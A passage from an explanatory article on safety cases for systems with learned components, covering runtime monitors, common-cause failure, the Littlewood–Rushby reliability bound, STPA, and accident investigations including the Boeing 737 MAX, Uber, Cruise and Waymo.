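Many of these misses would have been harmless. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes a missed object from a miss that leads to a collision, and argues that a monitor should ideally intervene only in the second case. This could remove many alarms, since only about 8% of the obstacles that Bansal and colleagues considered posed a risk of collision. But predicting collisions is hard. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025),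 a monitor that raised one false alarm every two minutes detected between 34% and 54% of collision episodes. With one false alarm every 30 seconds, it detected between 71% and 84%. The test used only 50 minutes of recorded driving, too little to measure a rate that drivers might tolerate, such as one false alarm an hour.

### Small operational design domains

An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to operate. Narrowing it can make a simple guard good enough. Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers could strongly assure a radar with automatic braking if its only purpose were to prevent forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour.

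One such guard covers very little of a journey, so the proposal is to use several, each for its own "micro-ODD". In dense traffic, the car might use radar and emergency braking. On an open highway, it might use cameras that look further ahead, process the images without machine learning, and slow down when needed. Each guard would raise fewer false alarms because it would be active only in conditions that suit it.

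The system then needs a selector to choose the right guard, and this will probably require machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the selector to be easier to assure than full perception, because telling a highway from a city street is much simpler than finding every pedestrian. This is plausible, and a satellite position and a map could often identify the type of road without any learning. Temporary conditions are harder to handle. If roadworks bring people on foot onto a highway, the map still shows a highway, and the selector may keep the wrong guard active.

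The waste store is an easier case because the operator controls the conditions and can install drains instead of relying on software to detect puddles.

### What a monitored sensor leaves to prove

Adelard's safety case templates show what an operator who keeps a learned sensor would still have to argue. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote them for Dstl, the UK's defence research laboratory. The template for a monitored sensor makes four main claims:

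- The sensor performs at a stated level, such as detecting 80% of pedestrians who are visible for at least one second.
- The guards detect when the sensor may be failing or when conditions are outside its limits.
- A recovery action, such as slowing down, then keeps the system safe.
- The sensor, the guards and the recovery action are enough in combination.

The template has three kinds of guard. An environment guard checks the operating conditions, a health guard checks the state of the network, and a behaviour guard checks that inputs and outputs stay within set bounds. Bloomfield and colleagues keep machine learning out of the guards in their example because machine learning could make the guards impossible to verify.

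Suppose the inspection robot's network reports a clear path while a worker is crouching in the aisle. The lamps are on, so the environment guard detects no problem. The health guard alters the image slightly and gets the same answer. The behaviour guard accepts "clear path" because it is a normal output. All three guards work as designed, and the robot drives on. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor may not detect a wrong output that stays within the permitted range.

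The fourth claim therefore needs evidence of what proportion of dangerous misses set off at least one guard. In the earlier example, tests of the obstacle detector fell short of the target by a factor of ten, so the guards would have to catch nine misses in ten. The runway monitors caught about half of the errors. The guards must also meet the other requirements, such as independence from the sensor.

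### Tasks that a monitor can check without learned perception

When the hazard depends on something that a conventional instrument measures, engineers can describe the limits of safe operation in terms that are easier to assure than the learned component.

| What the monitor must prevent | What it measures | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving a permitted area | Position and speed | People who enter the area |
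| Hitting a wall or other fixed structure | Position on a map | Changes since the survey |
| Hitting a stationary object | Distance to the nearest surface | Objects too small or low to detect; fog |
| Injuring someone on contact | Speed and contact | Parts of the machine without a bumper |
| Hitting a moving person | Distance, with an assumed top speed for the person | People who move faster than assumed |
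| Ignoring a temporary sign or misgrading corrosion | Nothing suitable | The whole task |

Whether the monitor can be simple around moving people depends largely on the machine's speed. A monitor that cannot predict what someone will do has to assume they will walk straight into the machine's path. The inspection robot takes 1.3 seconds to stop from 1 metre per second. A worker walking at 1.5 metres per second covers about 2 metres in that time, so the robot has to stop for anyone within 2 metres of its path. In a store that few people enter, these stops are a minor inconvenience.

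The car in the first example takes 2.5 seconds to stop. Someone running at 3 metres per second covers 7.5 metres in that time, so the car would have to brake for almost everyone on the pavement to rule out a collision. To drive at a normal speed, it has to predict who is likely to step into the road, and so far that has required learned perception.

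## How much reliability does a monitor add?

A monitor with its own simple sensor can catch some of a network's failures, but a safety case also has to say how many. Suppose the inspection robot's obstacle detector fails on one demand in 1,000, and so does a monitor that backs it up. It is tempting to multiply:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

By the 3/n rule, showing this directly would take about 3 million failure-free demands, whereas 3,000 for each component support the two separate figures. The multiplication would save a huge amount of testing if it were valid. The correct formula is

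P(both fail) = P(detector fails) × P(monitor fails, given that the detector has failed).

The second factor equals 1/1,000 only if the failures are *independent*, meaning that the monitor is as likely to fail when the detector fails as at any other time. If one in ten of the detector's failures also defeats the monitor, the pair fails on one demand in 10,000, a hundred times more often than if the failures were independent. If all of them do, the pair fails on one demand in 1,000 and the monitor adds no reliability. Each component has the same failure rate in all these cases, so testing the components separately cannot show which case applies.

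In a *common-cause failure*, components fail for the same reason. The reason may be physical, such as a shared power supply, or it may be a shared assumption. If two teams assume that workers always stand upright, their components may both miss a crouching worker, even if the teams share no equipment or code.

### Separate teams make the same mistakes

Some engineers hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking a vote among their outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Without consulting each other, students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before it was run on a million random inputs. The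 versions were individually very reliable, but two or more failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these 48 programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 115. Many of the programs had the same fault. The specification asked for the smallest circle that contains three points, but these programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger.

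Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one very poor program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, and any two good programs could outvote it. Voting did little about the shared fault, and the groups that failed at all failed on about 416 inputs on average.

Eckhardt and Lee explained such results by supposing that some inputs are hard for everyone. Let θ(x) be the chance that a program by a randomly chosen team fails on input x. Two teams that work separately both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

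P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose 1% of the robot's demands involve a worker who is crouching or half hidden, and each of two detectors misses one in ten of these workers but detects everyone else. Each detector then fails on one demand in 1,000. Both fail together on 1% × 1/10 × 1/10 of demands, or one in 10,000.

Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to components built by different methods. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative. A camera does badly in the dark, where a laser scanner works well, and the scanner may miss a shiny surface that the camera picks up. Such a pair could fail together even less often than the product of their failure probabilities suggests, which is a good reason to give a monitor a different kind of sensor. However, the covariance is hard to estimate for a particular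 system. Airbus has long used diverse flight-control software, and Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, knew of no critical failure in the systems that used it. They concluded that diversity works on average, but that there is little evidence of how much it helps.

Measuring how often the monitor misses the detector's failures takes as much testing as multiplying the two failure rates was supposed to save. To show that the monitor misses at most one in 100 of these failures, engineers need about 300 of them, all caught. If the detector fails once in 1,000 demands, collecting 300 failures takes about 300,000 demands. By the 3/n rule, 300,000 failure-free demands on the pair would be enough to show that it fails at most once in 100,000 demands, the same figure that multiplying gives. Engineers can save time by staging situations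 that defeat the detector, but they must then show that these resemble the ones that will occur in use.

### Learned models share errors too

A second neural network adds less reliability as a monitor if it tends to make the same errors as the first. Most of the recent measurements of shared errors come from language models, because researchers have large sets of graded answers to compare. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same developer shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even when their developers and designs differed. Upgrading both components may therefore make each fail less often but increase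 the share of failures they have in common.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the overlap that would occur by chance from the rest. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

One study asked 15 models to judge whether statements were true, and also read the models' judgements from their internal activity. By one reading, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between the two models from 0.36 to 0.26. But the rate at which both models accepted a false statement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and by another reading that rate rose slightly.

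These models made many errors, so much of the overlap would have occurred by chance. Correlation matters far more when failures are rare. If each component fails with the same small probability p, both fail together with probability of roughly p² + ρp. With p = 1/1,000 and ρ = 0.26, that is about once in 3,800 demands, compared with once in a million if the failures were independent. For both to fail at most twice in a million demands, ρ could be no more than 0.001. A safety case could hardly assume a value that low, although correlations measured on common errors may not apply to rare ones.

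Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. In Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicted fewer than one. With an average correlation of 0.391, the number of effectively independent votes was

9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2,

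and no number of similar judges could raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

Even if engineers know how often each pair of three networks misses the same worker, they still do not know how often all three do. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 models all failed on 17 of 330 maths problems, about twice as many as expected from the correlations between pairs of models.

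Networks that interpret images may share fewer errors than language models do, but Bloomfield and Rushby expect some scenes to be hard for any perception system. They also doubt that collecting more data will eventually cover all such scenes. On a web page of the research institute SRI, Rushby mentions a collection in which 26 scenarios covered half of all pedestrian accidents, while 5,287 were needed to cover the other half.

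### A bound that needs no independence between failures

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply the probabilities safely by changing the claim about the monitor. The problem came up in the early 1990s at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults, so it was required to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

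The complex system, A, has a probability p of failing on a random demand. The simple system, B, is described by the probability q that it has any fault that could ever make it miss a demand, rather than by a failure rate. If q is 1/100, there is a 99% chance that B will never miss a demand, however long it runs. This value of q can be pictured as 100 equally skilled teams building and checking such a system in the same way, with one of them leaving a fault in it.

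When a demand occurs, there are four possibilities.

| | B has no fault | B has a fault |
|---|---|---|
| A works | Safe | Safe, because A acts |
| A fails | Safe, because B acts | Possible accident |

An accident is possible only if A fails on this demand and B has a fault. B might still work by luck, but Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that a faulty B fails every time A does. This gives

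P(pair fails) ≤ P(A fails and B has a fault).

The remaining step is to show that these two events are independent. B either has a fault or does not, and this is the same for every demand. When A fails, engineers learn that the demand was probably a hard one. A hard demand makes it more likely that a faulty B will fail, but it does not make it more likely that B has a fault in the first place. The probabilities therefore multiply:

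P(pair fails) ≤ p × q.

The two systems' failures may still be strongly correlated. The bound allows for this by assuming the worst case, in which a faulty B fails whenever A does.

With p = 1/1,000 and q = 1/100, the probability that the pair fails on a given demand is at most 1 in 100,000. Suppose the robot's operator picks one of the 100 teams' monitors without knowing which is faulty. In a million demands, the detector fails about 1,000 times. A fault-free monitor catches all of these failures, and in the worst case the faulty one catches none. The worst-case average over the 100 monitors is therefore about 10 accidents per million demands. Any single robot, however, has either no accidents of this kind or up to one per 1,000 demands, and the figure of 1 in 100,000 reflects the operator's uncertainty about which.

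Claiming that a monitor has only a 1% chance of containing a fault is much stronger than claiming that it fails on 1% of demands, because a monitor with that failure rate might fail on exactly the demands where the detector also fails.

| What engineers know about the monitor | How often the pair fails, if the detector fails once in 1,000 demands |
|---|---|
| It fails once in 1,000 demands, independently of the detector | Once in 1,000,000 |
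| It has a 1% chance of containing any fault | At most once in 100,000 |
| It misses one in ten of the detector's failures | Once in 10,000 |
| It fails once in 100 demands, and the overlap is unknown | At most once in 1,000 |

This is the most exact argument for making the monitor analysable. Engineers can plausibly claim that a component has no faults only if it is simple enough to inspect or prove correct. If the monitor relies on a neural network's list of obstacles, they already know that the network will sometimes miss one, so q is 1 and the bound is no better than the detector's own failure rate.

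The bound also shows that the monitor may not need to contribute much. In the earlier example, 3,000 tests supported a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands, and the target was one in 10,000. A monitor with q = 1/10 would be enough to meet that target.

### When p and q are uncertain

The derivation treats p and q as known, but a safety assessor has to estimate them, and one discovery can change both estimates. If the detector fails in testing, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the safety requirement, and so doubt the monitor too.

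Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that the requirement is right, in which case p is 1/2,000 and q is 1/200. If it is wrong, both are eleven times higher. The averages are still 1/1,000 and 1/100. But the average of the product is

0.9 × (1/2,000 × 1/200) + 0.1 × (11/2,000 × 11/200) ≈ 1/31,000,

more than three times the 1/100,000 that comes from multiplying the averages.

Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability C that some fault affects both channels, and assuming that the pair then always fails. Once C has absorbed everything that could link the two estimates, the bound is approximately

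C + p × q.

They suggest 1/100,000 for C, which is also the recommended limit for claims about common-cause failure in UK civil nuclear work. The example then comes to about one failure in 50,000 demands. C also limits what better components can achieve. If p and q were both 1/10,000, their product would be one in 100 million, but the total would still be about one in 100,000.

Littlewood and Povyakalo proposed an alternative that they summarised as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that p is below 1/1,000, and equally confident that q is below 1/100, can be at least 90% confident that their product is below 1/100,000. This holds however the doubts are related, because the product can exceed the limit only if at least one claim is wrong. But the method puts no limit on how unreliable the pair might be in the remaining 10% of cases.

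### Sensors, fallbacks and false alarms

A program can be free of faults, but a scanner can still fail to register dark overalls, and brakes wear out. Let s be the proportion of the detector's failures in which the monitor's sensor misses the danger too, and f the proportion in which the fallback does not work. The bound becomes

C + p × (q + s + f).

If s is 1/200 and f is 1/1,000, the example gives about one accident in 38,000 demands. Engineers have to estimate s and f for the situations in which the detector fails, so overlap is a problem here too. For example, a wet floor might confuse the detector with reflections and also lengthen the robot's stopping distance.

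False alarms are harder to keep rare than missed dangers, because the monitor can raise a false alarm at any time, while a danger it misses matters only when the detector has failed. A monitor that runs every 0.15 seconds makes 24,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million gives a false alarm, the robot stops needlessly about every 42 hours. Such a stop delays the robot but is usually harmless.

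In other systems a needless intervention can cause an accident. Suppose a car's monitor brakes hard for no reason once for every real demand, and one in 10,000 of these stops causes a serious crash. This adds 1/10,000 to the risk per demand, almost four times the total from everything else in the example. Littlewood and Rushby estimate that where false alarms are dangerous, the chance that the monitor has a fault that causes them may have to be as low as one in a million. This limit could be relaxed if tests showed that such a fault would rarely take effect.

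A fault-free monitor can also do harm if it checks the wrong thing. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor was designed to treat any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as bad data and reset part of the electronics in response. The aircraft was stalling and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered the reset as designed, which blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover.

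Measures against false alarms can make a monitor depend on the system it checks. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device could detect low fuel, but the aircraft ignored its warning unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to avoid false alarms. They suggest monitoring how fuel is distributed among the tanks, which could have revealed the problem much earlier and seems unlikely to cause false alarms.

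### Evidence for q

To support a low q, engineers would take the monitored property directly from the safety case. For the robot this might be "stop for anything within 2 metres of the path". They would write the property formally, prove that the program satisfies it, check the proof by machine, and test the finished monitor without finding a failure. A proof does not make q zero, because it can leave the gaps described earlier, such as a wrong specification. Littlewood and Rushby consider values from 1/100 to 1/10,000 credible. They say nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities, so they used the cautious end of the range in their example.

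If the monitor fails even once in the final assessment, the claim no longer holds, because the monitor certainly had a fault. Littlewood and Rushby say the developers must then replace it entirely. The developers may still repair faults they find earlier in development.

Tests without failures can lower q, but only for faults that would show up fairly often. Suppose engineers start with q = 1/10 and believe that a faulty monitor would fail on at least one demand in 100. A faulty monitor would then have at most a 9% chance of passing 240 tests, since 0.99²⁴⁰ ≈ 0.09. By Bayes' rule, passing them reduces q to about

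(0.1 × 0.09)/(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.09) ≈ 1/100.

These tests would almost certainly miss a fault that appeared on only one demand in 100,000, so the engineers need the proof to rule it out.

A track record would be more objective. If a company had built 300 similar monitors in the same way and none had shown a fault, the 3/n rule would support q = 1/100 with 95% confidence, provided any faults would have been found. Few companies have built that many, so q will usually rest largely on expert judgement.

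Assessors may also hesitate to accept that a component will never fail. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, extend the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel, which fails too rarely to matter in practice. If ε is the highest failure rate that counts as quasi-perfect, and q is now the chance that the monitor's failure rate is higher than ε, the pair fails with probability at most p × q + ε. With ε at one in a million, the bound in the example rises only from 10 failures per million demands to 11.

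## Do accidents come from opaque components or from interactions?

A bound such as p × q treats accidents as the result of component failures. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who ran the 1986 experiment with Knight, thinks this leaves out many accidents. She writes in the *STPA Handbook* that unsafe interactions between components can also cause accidents, even when no component has failed. If she is right, a robot with one neural network may be no safer than one with four.

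Her colleague John Thomas uses a landing at Warsaw in September 1993 as an example. The software of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 blocked reverse thrust and the spoilers (panels that press the aircraft onto the runway) during flight, because using them in the air could cause a crash. It released them only when it detected either fast-turning wheels or a load of 6.3 tonnes on the landing gear. The aircraft touched down on one side in a crosswind, and its wheels slid on the wet runway without turning properly. According to Thomas (2018), reverse thrust stayed off for 9 seconds, until the aircraft was 1,525 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. Two people died. The software was simple and worked as its designers intended. Airbus later lowered the load threshold to 2 tonnes.

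The sociologist Charles Perrow had made a broader argument in 1984, that in some systems so many parts affect each other in unplanned ways, with so little slack between them, that accidents are normal. Replacing one opaque component with several analysable ones adds pairs of components that might interact. A system with k components has k(k − 1)/2 such pairs. If the inspection robot has an obstacle detector, a planner and a motor controller, there are 3 pairs. If designers replace the detector with a laser scanner, a rule program and a motor cut-off, all of which are analysable, there are five components and 10 pairs. Many of these pairs will never affect each other, but engineers still have to establish which ones.

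There is little guidance on doing this. In *Controlling interactions between components*, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy asks developers to identify and manage unsafe interactions, but under approaches for demonstrating that they have done so, the page has only "To be determined".

### STPA and one control loop

Leveson's own method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a matter of control. Analysts decide which losses they want to prevent, draw a diagram of what controls what, look for control actions that could be unsafe, and then work out how each could come about (Thomas, 2020, *STPA Introduction*).

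The diagram consists of loops. In the inspection robot, one loop contains the monitor (a controller), the brakes it commands, the moving robot, and the scanner readings sent back to the monitor. The monitor also holds a *process model*, its stored picture of the robot and the aisle. Accidents often happen when this model is wrong, according to *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013), which also lists four ways a control action can be hazardous.

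| Type of hazardous action | Example for the command "brake" |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The scanner does not register dark overalls, so the monitor does not brake |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The robot stops in the only doorway during an evacuation |
| Given too early or too late | The monitor acts on an old reading and brakes too late |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The monitor releases the brakes while a worker is still beside the wheels |

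Analysts then look for causes, including those that involve no failure. Suppose the navigation software makes the robot back up and try another route after ten seconds without moving. The scanner covers only the area in front. The robot stops for a worker ahead, waits ten seconds, reverses, and hits someone standing behind it. The scanner, the monitor and the navigation software all met their requirements. The monitor's designers assumed that a stopped robot would stay stopped, and the navigation team did not know about this assumption.

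Unlike a proof about the monitor, an STPA diagram might reveal this hazard, because it shows two controllers commanding the same wheels. But STPA does not estimate the probability of the accident, and analysts can still leave a controller off the diagram or fail to think of the second worker.

### When a safeguard adds danger

Adding a safeguard also adds interactions. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that posting more guards at nuclear sites could make the sites less secure. He gave three reasons. An added safeguard can share or introduce a fault that defeats the others. People may do less because they expect someone else to act. They may also take more risks because they feel protected, as workers might by walking closer to a robot that always stops.

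*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a generic security system, and the results supported two of the three hypotheses. Engineering has direct examples. In 1966, some of the fuel in the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan melted after a zirconium plate that engineers had added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the coolant. When NASA flew an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control system, every software problem in the flight tests came from the program that managed the duplication, while the much simpler control software worked perfectly.

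Leaving out a safeguard can be just as harmful. An Amazon delivery drone lost engine power in flight and crashed during testing in Oregon in December 2024. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) record, attributes the crash to a wrong altitude indication after a software update. The previous model had two metal prongs underneath as a backup for detecting the ground, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025). Such prongs would not yet have touched the ground, so they could have contradicted the altitude reading. They might therefore have prevented the crash, even though a similar check that the aircraft had landed contributed to the one at Warsaw. Sagan's argument is therefore a reason to analyse how each safeguard affects the rest of the system, but a poor reason to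 prefer fewer safeguards.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a control program called MCAS, which moved the tail to push the nose down when the wings met the air at too steep an angle. Each aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. In the 2018 Lion Air crash, the sensor in use read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots pulled it up, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times.

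MCAS moved the tail by a set amount when a few conditions were met, and an engineer could read all of its logic. It had no learned component, so limiting opaque components would have made no difference. The Indonesian investigators found that its reliance on one sensor had met all certification requirements. Boeing had assumed in its analysis that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement and correct it quickly. But the faulty sensor also set off several warnings, which made it harder for the crew to see what was wrong.

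Unlike at Warsaw, a sensor gave false readings here. The error was so dangerous because the sensor fed a program that could act repeatedly and whose design relied on an assumption about the pilots. Boeing's revised MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and cannot push the nose down further than the pilots can pull it up. These are all changes to readable rules that Boeing could have made before the crashes, but people don't always question a rule just because they can read it.

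### Uber in Tempe

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had trouble with perception and kept changing its classification of her. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains that these changes were so harmful because the software stopped using the record of where she had been each time the classification changed. It often treated her as a stationary object outside the car's path, although she was walking steadily towards it. The design also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

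The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 metres from her and travelling at 19 metres per second. At 7 metres per second squared, the hardest braking Uber allowed, the car needed about 27 metres to stop. A rule intended to prevent violent reactions to false alarms then suppressed braking for one second. After that, because the permitted braking could not prevent a collision, another rule called for a warning sound and a gradual slowdown. If the car had braked as hard as Uber allowed as soon as the software recognised the emergency, it would have hit her at about 8 metres per second instead of 17, ignoring any delay in the brakes.

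Volvo, which made the car, had fitted its own automatic emergency braking. This system was inactive whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the brake module couldn't rank commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming perfect sensors. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 4.5 metres per second in the other three. The NTSB concluded that the crash was probably caused by the human operator being distracted by her phone, and that Uber's poor safety management contributed.

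The classifier was the component most likely to have been opaque, while the rules about tracking and braking were ordinary design decisions that a reviewer could have examined. Reducing the classifier's authority could have saved the pedestrian, but reducing the number of opaque components would have done little, since one classifier was enough to cause the problem. When the car was 2.5 seconds away from her, it had about 48 metres left and needed 28 metres to stop. A tracker that kept her earlier positions however the classifier labelled her could have shown that she was crossing.

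### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it set off again and dragged her about 6 metres. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned.

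The collision detection software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The taxi was programmed to respond by pulling over out of traffic and reaching a "minimal risk condition", an industry term for a stable stop that should make a further crash less likely. It stopped early only because the trapped woman made a wheel slip, which triggered a separate response to loss of traction. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 30 metres. The technical investigation found no hardware or software failure.

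Opaque components contributed to the initial impact. The taxi had accelerated while the woman was crossing its lane because a learned component predicted that she would be clear by the time the taxi arrived. After the other car hit her, the taxi tracked her only intermittently. Braking the moment she re-entered the lane would have avoided any contact. Better perception would have helped, but a taxi that had to drive among people could not do without perception.

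The dragging depended on a rule that anyone at Cruise could have read. The company recalled 950 vehicles over it. NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, quotes the recall notice, which describes cars that pull over when they should remain stationary. A rule that kept the taxi still until remote staff had looked at the scene would have prevented the dragging. Staff connected to the taxi within five seconds, but by then it was already moving. Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis blocking the streets may have encouraged the quick pullover. If so, a measure meant to solve one problem created another. Parts of the technical report are heavily redacted, and Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light.

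### A school bus in Austin

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026) describes a more recent case. On 12 January 2026, an empty driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus.

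These findings are preliminary, and NTSB has not yet determined why the assistant gave the wrong answer. Perception in such a car is largely learned, but Waymo had already limited the perception system's authority by having the car refer a doubtful case to a person. The car stopped correctly, then committed a violation because of that person's answer. Using fewer opaque components would not have corrected the answer. A rule that the car must wait until the bus drives away or retracts its stop arms, whatever the assistant says, might have helped. The rule would still depend on the car's perception of the bus, and a car stopped for a broken-down bus could wait a long time.

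In December 2025, a month before this incident, Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the regulator opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026. A recall query examines whether an earlier recall fixed the problem.

### Readable rules and contracts

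In all four cases, a rule acted on a wrong reading without an adequate check. The reading came from a sensor on the 737 MAX, from software in Tempe and San Francisco, and from a person in Austin. Supporters of analysable components can reply to Leveson that readable rules make such links between readings and actions much easier to find and repair. After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes. If one large network had done both the tracking and the braking, engineers would have had no such rule to change and would have had to retrain the network.

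Engineers can also search for interactions before an accident. In the reversing robot example, the brakes can be on or off, the navigation software can be driving forward, waiting or reversing, and a worker can be ahead, behind or absent. That makes 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 combinations, which a model checker could explore immediately. It would find the collision if the engineers had thought to include a worker behind the robot.

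Contracts between components, like the one between the robot's decision program and its perception, make such assumptions explicit. In *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025) of DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships, describe contracts for an autonomous ferry. They turned to contracts after a single safety case for the ferry's navigation became unmanageable. For example, the ferry's motion planner assumes that it receives data on all detected obstacles, and another component guarantees to supply the data.

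For each contract, engineers ask whether the guarantee could fail even if every assumption were true. For each link between contracts, they ask whether one component could meet its guarantee while another component's assumption, which depends on that guarantee, was false. Contracts for two parts of the Cruise taxi might have looked like this.

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Collision detection | The sensors track the object until impact | Reports which side of the taxi was hit |
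| Pullover | Nobody is under the taxi or touching it | Moves the taxi to the roadside without injuring anyone |

Even a correct report of a side impact does not show that nobody is under the taxi, because a person hit from the side can fall under the wheels. A reviewer could have found this flaw by reading the design, and required the taxi to stay where it was until someone had checked underneath it.

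The same contracts could also have missed the danger. The pullover's designers might never have written down the assumption that nobody was underneath. Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when they discussed whether the taxi could have tracked a pedestrian through such an impact, and people seldom write down assumptions about events they consider absurd. In collision detection, the assumption about tracking was false because the taxi's own body hid much of the area close to it from the laser scanners, and it would have taken measurements to show that. A contract also would not have made the learned prediction of the woman's path more accurate.

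The 737 MAX shows a further limit of contracts, because Boeing did state an assumption about how pilots would respond, and it was wrong. McGeorge and Glomsrud think that, besides contracts, analysts usually need a model of which parts have the authority to do what, such as an STPA diagram, because failures that emerge from the whole system would otherwise be very hard to find.

### What a few accidents can show

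The two 737 MAX crashes disprove the idea that a control system is safe once it has no opaque components, but they do not show how often accidents come from interactions. Readable rules or procedures contributed to all four cases. Even if the four were a random sample of all accidents involving automation, readable rules or procedures could have contributed to as few as 47% of such accidents at the 95% confidence level, since 0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05. But the four are well-known cases that bear on the argument, so they do not support even that figure.

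Investigations may also understate the role of opaque components. An investigator can quote the rule that suppressed Uber's brakes, but can rarely tell which weights in a network led to a wrong label. An analyst who looks for interactions, by contrast, will nearly always find some. Thomas (2015), in *STPA Day 2*, warns against "root cause seduction", the habit of settling on one cause when an accident always has several. By that reasoning, it is a mistake to ask whether the Cruise crash came from poor perception or from the pullover rule, because the woman's injuries depended on both.

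Accident reports also leave out the accidents that simple guards prevented. To find out whether limiting opaque components makes systems safer, researchers would need to compare accident rates for designs that do the same job with different numbers of them, but fleet records do not provide this comparison.

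## Systems in which a language model does most of the work

Suppose the manager of the waste store uses a language model as an assistant. It reads her email, looks up inspection reports, and writes and sends replies. The rest of the system is little more than a mail program and some code that passes text between it and the model. The model is the only opaque component, and the assistant can't work without it. The designers can still give the model smaller tasks or less authority, for example by letting it write drafts but not send them.

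Bloomfield and Rushby arrange systems by how much of the work AI does. Systems at one end use AI only for perception, as in a driverless car, and surround it with plenty of conventional engineering. Systems further along use AI for one fixed purpose, such as logistics. Engineers can list the hazards of such a system and work out how reliable it has to be. A system at the other end is a general-purpose language model with a few instructions and the ability to act, for instance by pressing buttons on a computer screen. People use these systems for almost any job done at a computer.

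The manager's assistant is close to that end, where a safety case is much harder to write. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers discover what such a model can do only after training it, and that there is often no settled right answer to test it against. Updating the model also casts doubt on earlier tests, as retraining the obstacle detector does, but the supplier may do this without telling the operator.

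### Training a model to behave well

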